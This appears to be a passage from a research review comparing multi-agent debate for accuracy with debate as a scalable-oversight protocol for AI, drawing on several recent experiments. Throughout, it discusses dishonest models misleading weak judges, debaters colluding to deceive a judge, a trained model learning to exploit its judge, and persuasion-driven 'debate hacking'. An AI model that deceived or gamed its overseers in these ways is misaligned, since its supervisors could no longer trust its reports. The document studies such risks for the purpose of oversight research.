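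GPT-4o's original sum, 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, leaves out one of the sevens. Claude pointed this out only in the third turn, just as GPT-4o switched, so this objection can't have persuaded it. In the ordinary debate about the same puzzle, Claude objected directly to the missing seven, and the judge cited that flaw when it chose 3/7. Both protocols got the right answer here, but the adversarial one gave the judge a better reason for it.

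### 62.1% against 49.2%

The very hard questions came from three sets: GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions in more than 100 subjects. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases where the two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the models they judged.

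They compared the new protocol with an ordinary debate, in which each model defends its original answer for five turns, and with double consultancy. The table gives average accuracy over the three question sets and two judges, with disagreement resolution in the last column.

| Models | Judge alone, % | Stronger model alone, % | Double consultancy, % | Debate, % | Resolution, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
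| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. It led in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and in eight of those the lead was larger than chance would explain.

One of the two answers is always right, so a judge who picked at random would score 50%. Debate, at 49.2%, did not help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution scored 62.1%, less than the 64.6% a judge would have scored by always taking the stronger model's answer. With GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy, which gives the judge two separate cases with no exchange between them, also scored higher than either kind of discussion. That was mainly because of Humanity's Last Exam, where double consultancy scored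 57–58% and disagreement resolution 38–39%.

Because a supervisor doesn't always know which model is stronger, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample in which each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, averaging about 59% to debate's 42%. Always trusting one model would score about 50% on this sample, so the exchange helped, though again not with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where disagreement resolution scored about 35%.

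The size of the gain depends on whether the models change wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The published counts of what each model did at each turn are enough to calculate both rates.

| Model | Gave up a wrong answer, % of turns | Gave up a right answer, % of turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 44 |
| GLM-4.6 | 69 | 59 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48 | 27 |

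GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its agreement was no sign that an answer was correct. It behaved like the agents in multi-agent debates that drop correct answers after reading other agents' mistakes. Kimi was the only one of the four that was much more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, and the pair that included it did best.

The judge's ability also affects which protocol does better. With GPT-4o and Claude as the models, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. The new protocol beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can follow the arguments in a debate and learn from the conflict.

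### The formula, worked twice

Jiang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the judge's accuracy. A discussion that begins with one right and one wrong answer can end in three ways. The models agree on the right answer with probability T, agree on the wrong one with probability W, or still disagree with probability D. In plainer notation than the paper's, the judge's accuracy is about

(1 − a)T + (1 − d)qD

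Here a is the probability that the judge rejects an agreed answer, and d is the probability that a judge given two answers picks neither. When the judge picks one, it picks the right one with probability q. W doesn't appear because a judge that nearly always accepts an agreed answer is nearly always wrong when the agreement is wrong. In an ordinary debate neither side may switch, so D is 1 and the accuracy is (1 − d)q.

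Here is a made-up case with two honest models. Out of 100 disputes, they end up agreeing on the right answer in 70 and on the wrong one in 20, and 10 stay open. The judge rejects 1% of agreed answers, always picks one of the two answers in an open dispute, and picks the right one 60% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.753

After an ordinary debate the same judge would be right 60% of the time, so the discussion adds 15 points.

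Now suppose that one of the two models never concedes a false answer. It starts with the false answer in 50 of the 100 disputes. In the other 50 everything goes as before, with 35 right agreements, 10 wrong ones and 5 open disputes. In the 50 where it starts out wrong, the pair can't agree on the truth. Its honest partner either gives way or holds out, and here it does each 25 times. Altogether there are now 35 right agreements, 35 wrong ones and 30 open disputes, and the judge's accuracy is

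0.99 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.527

This is lower than the 60% after a debate. In the 50 disputes where the stubborn model is wrong, the judge is right 30% of the time, compared with 60% after a debate. In general, if the honest partner gives way with probability g, the judge's accuracy on such disputes is q(1 − g), where q is the judge's accuracy after an ordinary debate. It reaches q only if the partner never gives way.

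Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and write that both protocols are "similarly vulnerable" to a dishonest model. Under their own formula, however, the cooperative protocol seems more vulnerable, because a dishonest model can win by persuading its partner or, if that fails, the judge. This might not hold if the judge is worse at settling disputes after a debate than after a cooperative exchange, which is possible because a debater has more opportunity to mislead the judge.

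### A judge that nearly always agrees

In the experiment, T determined almost every outcome. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed. Only 12 discussions were still open at the end, so the judge rarely had a narrow point of dispute to settle. This also explains why Jiang and colleagues' choice of judge made little difference. On GPQA with GPT-4o and Claude, the protocol scored 67.5% with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 65.9% with the much smaller Gemma.

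They regard this insensitivity as an advantage because the protocol works even with a very weak judge, but it is also a problem for supervision. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude mostly agreed on wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini approved nearly all of them. A judge that accepts almost any agreement checks little, so the system is close to a multi-agent debate between two different models. Jiang and colleagues do warn that an "agreement trap", their name for a shared wrong answer, could lead people to rely too much on the models.

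They also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is well calibrated. They measure calibration by β, the average squared gap between a model's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if it holds the right answer, 0 if not), and prove that T is at least 1 − 8β.

This guarantee is too weak to explain the results. The experiment counts high, medium and low confidence as 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the gap is never smaller than 0.25 and β is never smaller than 0.0625. Even the smallest possible β would guarantee only that T is at least 50%, which is chance level. The measured values of β ranged from about 0.07 when the models moved to or kept right answers to about 0.55 when they moved to or kept wrong ones.

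The choice of questions is another limit. Jiang and colleagues had the answers, so they could check that one of the two models was right. A supervisor without the answers can see that two models disagree but not whether either is right. If both are wrong in different ways, adopting the other's answer doesn't help. If they make the same mistake, they agree from the start and the question never reaches the discussion. The 62.1% therefore applies only to a selected set of disputes and isn't comparable with ordinary scores on these question sets.

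### Collaborating to find errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) make a similar case with a different task in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*. Their models read a response written by GPT-4 or Llama 2 and decide whether it contains an error. The response might be a maths problem that has to meet certain requirements, a check of a claim against evidence, or a decision on whether a question has an answer.

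Their collaborative version is less of a break with debate than it sounds. If the two models disagree about a response, each still has to defend its own verdict before a judge. But the prompt asks them to look for the truth together, and each turn has to include:

- two to four tests that would settle the question, applied to both sides;
- quotations, which a program checks against the text;
- the opponent's strongest correct point;
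- one way in which the model's own argument might fail, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

Debaters with the usual competitive prompt did poorly. They misread the requirements in their own favour, made overconfident claims, and drew attention to side issues, habits that Chen and colleagues call debate hacking. One debater dismissed the cost of a scooter, a stated requirement of the maths problem, as unnecessary.

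They scored the verdicts by F2, which combines the share of real errors that the judge catches with the share of its reported errors that are real, and gives more weight to the first. These are average scores for errors in GPT-4's responses. In the first three rows, the model named first also acts as the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
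| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 57.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o mini twice, Mistral 7B as judge | 82.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate in every row, but by widely varying margins. The first two rows use the same pair of models, and the lead shrinks from 29 points to 6 when Llama becomes the judge. The last row is closest to oversight because the judge is clearly weaker than the debaters. In that row, even collaborative debate scored well below one copy of GPT-4o mini working alone.

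F2 also rewards a judge for marking too many responses as wrong. About 62% of GPT-4's responses contain an error, so a program that marked every response as wrong would score about 89, more than any result in the table. On F1, which weighs the two shares equally, that program would score about 77, and collaborative debate between GPT-4o mini and Llama scored 76. A pair of stronger reasoning models scored 80 on F1, compared with 75 for the better of the two alone.

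The results show that competitive debate led judges to miss many real errors, which is the more dangerous mistake for a supervisor. They are weaker evidence that collaboration helped judges tell good responses from bad ones. Liang and colleagues' method, which Chen and colleagues also class as competitive, scored below both single models on all three tasks when the debaters were Llama and GPT-4o mini.

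### What the opponent is for

Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both object to adversarial debate mainly because it rewards persuasion. A debater wins by convincing the judge, so it should use a misleading argument whenever that is more convincing than an honest one. Fixed sides make this worse because a debater can't admit a mistake it has noticed. In the puzzle about making 24, GPT-4o defended its wrong answer for all five rounds of the debate but gave it up in the cooperative version. A weak judge then has to choose between arguments that neither side has any reason to make clearer.

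Chen and colleagues support the objection with a proof that if both debaters care only about winning, the judge learns nothing from the debate and does best to ignore it. They compare this to "cheap talk" in game theory, where a speaker can say anything without penalty, so a listener with different interests has no reason to believe it. But the proof assumes that when the debaters play well, what they say is unrelated to which answer is right. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that this assumption is false, because a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

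Which side is right depends on whether the judge can check anything. If the judge can verify a quotation or divide 871 by 13, the liar's opponent can steer the debate towards a claim that the liar can't support. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment could check little on the questions they were given, and debate did no better than chance. Khan and colleagues' judges, who could rely on verified quotations, did much better.

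The proof for collaborative debate has a different problem. It shows that the judge does at least as well as before, but it assumes that both debaters aim to tell the judge as much as possible about the truth. Oversight is meant for models that might have some other goal, so a supervisor can't rely on this assumption, though it may be fair for today's models under a friendly prompt.

Defenders of adversarial debate can therefore answer that the opponent is there in case one model is dishonest, a possibility Jiang and colleagues set aside. This point goes back to Irving and colleagues and matters most in training. The judge accepted 605 of 607 joint answers, so if a developer rewarded two models for each accepted answer, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to agree quickly on anything plausible. In a debate, each model earns more by exposing the other's dishonesty.

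This reply shows that higher accuracy with sincere models is not enough reason to drop the opponent, but it doesn't solve the problem of a judge who can't follow the debate. Neither paper trained any models or included one that was trying to deceive. The simplest test would be to tell one of Jiang and colleagues' two models never to concede and count how often its partner gives way. The partner would probably give way often, since GPT-4o gave up its right answers in 86% of turns to a partner that was mistaken, not deceptive.

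## How the two methods differ and why they are confused

In debate for AI oversight, a supervisor relies on a model to catch a dishonest opponent, so it is a problem if the model drops its answer too readily. Multi-agent debate for accuracy is meant to get models to change their answers, as long as the new answers are better. Most of the other differences also follow from the purpose of each method.

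| | Multi-agent debate | Debate for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A more accurate answer | A sound verdict on work the judge can't fully check |
| Who decides | The agents, usually by a vote | A judge, either a person or a weaker model |
| What each model is rewarded for | Usually nothing, because the prompt only asks for an updated answer | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Changing one's answer | Success, if the new answer is right | Defeat |
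| Sincerity | Assumed | Not assumed |
| When it runs | Each time a user asks a question | Mainly during training |
| Right baseline | A vote with the same budget | The judge alone, and consultancy |
| What failure looks like | The agents agree on a wrong answer | The judge believes the wrong debater |

Not every experiment fits every row. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' version, for example, may agree with the solution it reviews. Engels and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that a simple debate assumes the two debaters really oppose each other, while advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge. Sudden agreement would then be a warning sign in oversight, whereas multi-agent debates usually end in agreement.

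### Why oversight doesn't assume sincerity

Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, explained the reasoning in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. An audience member asked why a debater should have to defend a claim it may not believe, when peer review works with authors who make claims in good faith and reviewers who look for faults. Bowman answered that peer review works because we are confident that people believe the claims they argue for. He didn't want to assume this about language models, whose motives may be alien. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

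Bowman's judge can also decline to decide. The judge reports a confidence, and if it is 75% for one answer, that answer's debater gets a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. A judge who thinks one debater argued much better but didn't fully make the case should stay at 50%. Bowman was content for many debates to end undecided as long as the confident verdicts were right. Du and colleagues' program always returns an answer, even if all the agents disagree.

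Training may override cooperative instructions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told one version of Bob, their critic, to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training Bob often conceded, but later he rarely did, and he raised the same kinds of objections under either prompt. Some were about real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The instruction was overridden because Bob's reward rose whenever the judge voted against Alice. A cooperative prompt may therefore be enough for a multi-agent debate between today's models, but its success there is weak evidence of how the same models would behave after training on a judge's verdicts.

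### The treasure chest with a judge

Either method can be applied to Du and colleagues' treasure-chest problem. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the original debate, one agent gave the correct total, 595, from the start, and the other adopted it after answering 225 and then 560.

In debate for oversight, one debater has to defend 595 and the other 560. Suppose the judge can read the question but can check only whether one subtraction is done correctly and whether the question calls for it.

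1. The debater for 595 says that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. The debater for 560 says that there are 140 rubies and 245 emeralds. They agree on the rubies, so the whole difference of 35 gems is in the emeralds.
2. The debater for 595 points out that its opponent got 245 by subtracting 35 from 280, and asks the judge to check that step.
3. The debater for 560 replies that 280 − 35 is indeed 245.
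4. The judge looks at the question, which takes 35 from the diamonds to get the rubies and takes nothing from the emeralds. The judge chooses 595.

A judge who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the debater's mistake, because 280 − 35 is 245.

The debater for 560 could try to shift the dispute to the number of rubies, but no whole number of rubies gives that total. With *r* rubies and twice as many emeralds, the chest holds 175 + 3*r* gems, and 175 + 3*r* = 560 gives *r* = 128⅓. So any defence of 560 must contain a false step, and the opponent's job is to direct the judge's one check to that step.

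In the original debate, the agents reached agreement on the right answer when one changed its answer from 560 to 595. With a judge, the same change would be a concession, and the debater would lose. A user of multi-agent debate gets the answer 595 because the agents agree on it. In a judged debate, the judge gets a reason to reject 560, and a developer can use the verdict to train the model not to misplace the subtraction again.

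The experimenter had to know that 595 was right in order to assign it. If the two debaters had been assigned 225 and 560, a judge forced to choose between them would have picked a wrong answer. Someone in Bowman's audience raised a similar worry about two AIs that are both confidently wrong because they lack the right theory. Bowman replied that the judge must check the evidence and the logic instead of rewarding the better performance, so a successful case will often come close to a proof. Such a judge would leave a debate between 225 and 560 undecided. Two agents in a multi-agent debate have no assigned sides, so they could abandon both answers and reach 595.

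### How the citations ran together

"Multi-agent debate" fits both methods, since each has several models exchanging arguments. The confusion can also be traced through the papers' citations.

In their related-work section, Du and colleagues call Irving and colleagues' proposal the "most similar" earlier work and describe it as a way to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents. They say the difference is that in the earlier proposal "humans are tasked with assessing these debates and determining safety." This is correct, but they do not mention that the debaters in that proposal are rewarded for winning. A reader could conclude that the only difference is the human judge, and that difference disappears when a language model is the judge, as in most later experiments.

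In *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) use multi-agent debate to check a model's guesses about what online shoppers might like. Their summary of earlier work closely follows that of Du and colleagues, from the list of prompting techniques to a nearly identical sentence about Irving and colleagues. Du and colleagues then explain the difference between the two methods. Yong and colleagues instead write that "these approaches enable more effective reasoning and factuality in language models," which presents Irving and colleagues' proposal for supervising AI as a technique for improving its answers.

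Other papers credit one method with the other's results. Zhang and colleagues list Khan and colleagues' oversight experiment among studies of multi-agent debate (MAD) and write that more persuasive models improved the "overall MAD performance". Khan and colleagues measured how often a judge who hadn't read a story picked the right answer to a question about it, so the "more truthful answers" in their title are the judge's. The mistake doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' own tests, but it makes a positive result about judges appear to conflict with mostly negative results about agents.

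*Towards Robust Argumentative Essay Understanding via TIDE* (Yin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers together for the claim that debate makes a system's responses more truthful, mainly because language models struggle to defend false claims. In Du and colleagues' paper, no agent has to defend a false claim, and the successful debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment were people. Only Khan and colleagues' experiment comes close to supporting that explanation.

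*RAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit the reasoning of language models, presents the two methods as one line of research. It begins with Irving and colleagues' proposal, moves on to the 2023 gains in factual accuracy, and then describes later findings that debate often does worse than a single model and that groups drift towards the majority's opinion. This account makes debate look like one idea that failed when researchers tested it properly, but the later findings concern only the accuracy method.

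Jiang and colleagues make the reverse mistake. Writing about oversight, they cite Huang and colleagues for the claim that models in a debate "essentially perform majority voting". But Huang and colleagues tested agents that answered freely and read each other's answers, whereas two models arguing fixed, opposite sides cannot form a majority.

Even an author who separates the two methods can cite evidence about one as if it were about the other. Qian distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for generating answers, and correctly describes Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments as a test of oversight. But Qian's introduction cites the same experiments as evidence that debate doesn't reliably beat a single well-prompted model or a vote. Kenton and colleagues scored a judge's answers after a debate and compared them with the same judge's answers alone and after consultancy.

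Several researchers now explicitly separate the two methods. Elasky and colleagues call the oversight method "judge-mediated debate" and distinguish it from methods that combine round-robin discussion with majority voting. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their training protocol with debate as "an inference-time improvement technique". Wynn and colleagues say that some researchers call the accuracy method "multi-agent deliberation", which would be a clearer name if more people used it.

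Wynn and colleagues use "multi-agent debate" for both methods and trace it back to the 2018 proposal of debate for AI oversight, while Zhang and colleagues call Du and colleagues' method the first multi-agent debate method. Both histories make sense given what each group means by the name. A few examples can't show how common the confusion is, but it appears in papers by specialists as well as outsiders.

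### Where the methods really overlap

The two methods are confused partly because they have real similarities. For example, both can run a debate at inference time. Irving and colleagues mentioned that a trained model could simulate a debate before it answers, and Bowman suggested replacing the human judge with a simulation when a question doesn't need the highest reliability. A program that does this answers a user's question by having models argue, just as multi-agent debate does. The difference is that the simulated judge stands in for a person whose verdicts trained the debaters. Bowman didn't expect ordinary users to run such debates. He saw the method as a last resort for verifying that a system is safe or that other ways of getting truthful answers work.

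The methods also overlap when developers train on the results of debates. Du and colleagues suggested that their debates could produce training data, and later researchers tried it. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) has agents debate a question, takes a majority vote in the last round, and trains a model on the responses that match the winning answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trains models to favour responses that lead to consensus. This raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed by the last round from 13.4% to 43.4%, and cut the share of answers that the program couldn't read from 11% to 0.6%.

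Those figures measure agreement and formatting, not accuracy. Consensus is a risky training target because agents can agree on a mistake. In Du and colleagues' MMLU test, at least a fifth of the answers the agents agreed on were wrong, and training on them would reinforce the errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses a closely related technique, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. There, however, training rewards the response that does more to persuade a judge against an opponent, rather than the one that agrees with other agents.

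Judge agents are the most visible overlap between the two methods. Of the five accuracy methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Multi-Persona and AgentVerse leave the final answer to a judge agent, and the other three take a vote. Yin and colleagues use a judge to protect an essay-marking system from bad training labels. When the system disagrees with a human label, the judge compares an explanation for each, and the system revises its marking criteria only if the judge prefers the explanation for the human label. A model is checking human work here, so the roles are nearly the reverse of those in oversight, despite the resemblance.

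In other designs, even the instructions combine the two methods. A prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater a verdict to defend and says that a judge will decide. It then asks for "collaborative truth-seeking" and tells the debater to adopt valid points from the other side and converge on the best-supported conclusion. A debater assigned the wrong verdict can't fully obey both instructions.

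A better way to tell the methods apart is to ask whether the judge is weaker or less informed than the debaters, and whether the procedure is meant to work even if a debater wants to mislead the judge. The presence of a judge is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish them.

### If debate loses to a vote, does it fail as oversight?

Multi-agent debate is rarely more accurate than a vote that uses the same amount of compute, but this is little evidence about whether debate helps with oversight, where the judge may lack information that the debaters have. If the judge hasn't read the story being debated, taking a vote over nine of its guesses doesn't supply the missing information, but one genuine quotation from the story could settle the question.

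A vote among the stronger model's answers is a more serious alternative to debate. A developer could treat the most common answer as correct and train on it, as in consensus training. This can work if the model's errors are honest and spread across different answers. If the model has a reason to give a particular false answer, most of its samples will probably give it, and that answer will win the vote. In a debate, the opponent at least has an incentive to expose the lie.

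The negative results do carry over when the judge is a copy of the debaters with the same information. Such a judge is in much the same position as an agent reading its peers' answers, and in both kinds of experiment the arguments added little. Something similar happened when the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic is better at this, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before using debate. They present this as a hypothesis that their five pairings support, not as a general law.

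### If debate improves answers, does it make AI safer?

A more accurate answer is safer when the danger comes from honest mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose. This is a good reason to care about multi-agent debate, or about a vote if it takes less compute. But the gains come from agents that were trying to answer correctly, so they are not evidence about a model that answers correctly when a developer can check its work and misleads people when nobody can.

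A system can also give accurate answers while its supervision is failing. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told both players to mislead a weakened judge, Alice's accuracy still peaked at about its usual level, but the judge's verdicts were less accurate than in ordinary debates. Checking only Alice's answers would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers have not yet shown the hoped-for safety benefit, even for debate designed for oversight. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested it on maths problems and left to future work whether training through debate reduces deception or scheming. Multi-agent debate for accuracy provides even less evidence of that benefit, because it doesn't include a dishonest model.

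### If debate helps the judge, does it give better answers?

A judge's gain from debate is measured against what the judge could do alone, which may be poor. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, for example, debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. If the stronger model is available and honest, a user may get a better answer by asking it directly. The judge's verdict is useful because the supervisor can't assume that honesty.

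Better judging can lead to better answers through training. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself. Alice, the model trained on the judge's verdicts, started slightly below that level and peaked at 74.7%, surpassing the judge. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

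Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put the probability that debate gave the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also scored only the final number, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a success.

The benefit also depended on how they trained the critic:

- Bob had to learn alongside Alice. Early trials with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and neither did trials that allowed draws.
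- Showing the judge two solutions to compare was not enough. Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.
- Knowing the truth did not make Bob convincing. When the researchers trained him with the answer key, he learned to recognize correct solutions fairly well, but he was slow to learn how to bring the judge to the right verdict.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give Bob a clear signal or too fixed on its initial judgment. Either would limit how much the judge can benefit from the debaters' ability. If prompted debaters make a judge more accurate, that is therefore a reason to try training, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will answer better, because the debaters will adapt to the judge and its accuracy may not last.

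### If agents conform, are AI judges unreliable?

Agents in a multi-agent debate often give up right answers when their peers disagree. A single judge normally reads one case for each answer, so it has no majority to follow. AI judges have other weaknesses, such as favouring longer criticisms or repeating a critic's claims without checking them. Researchers found these by studying judges, and couldn't have found them through experiments on conforming agents.

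The inference is much stronger for panels of judges that discuss their verdicts. Carro and colleagues found that, in panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident beforehand. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Similarly, in the accuracy literature, teams of different models overturned more wrong majorities than teams of copies did.

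Having the judges vote without talking removes the pressure to conform, but not shared mistakes. Copies of a model with the same blind spot will vote for the same wrong answer, as they do in self-consistency. None of Carro and colleagues' ways of combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. Human judges benefited more from working in groups. With a weighted vote, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

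Carro and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that diverse juries could make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit a judge's consistent errors. If a developer uses a panel of AI judges, the evidence from both literatures favours choosing different models and recording each one's verdict before it sees the others'.
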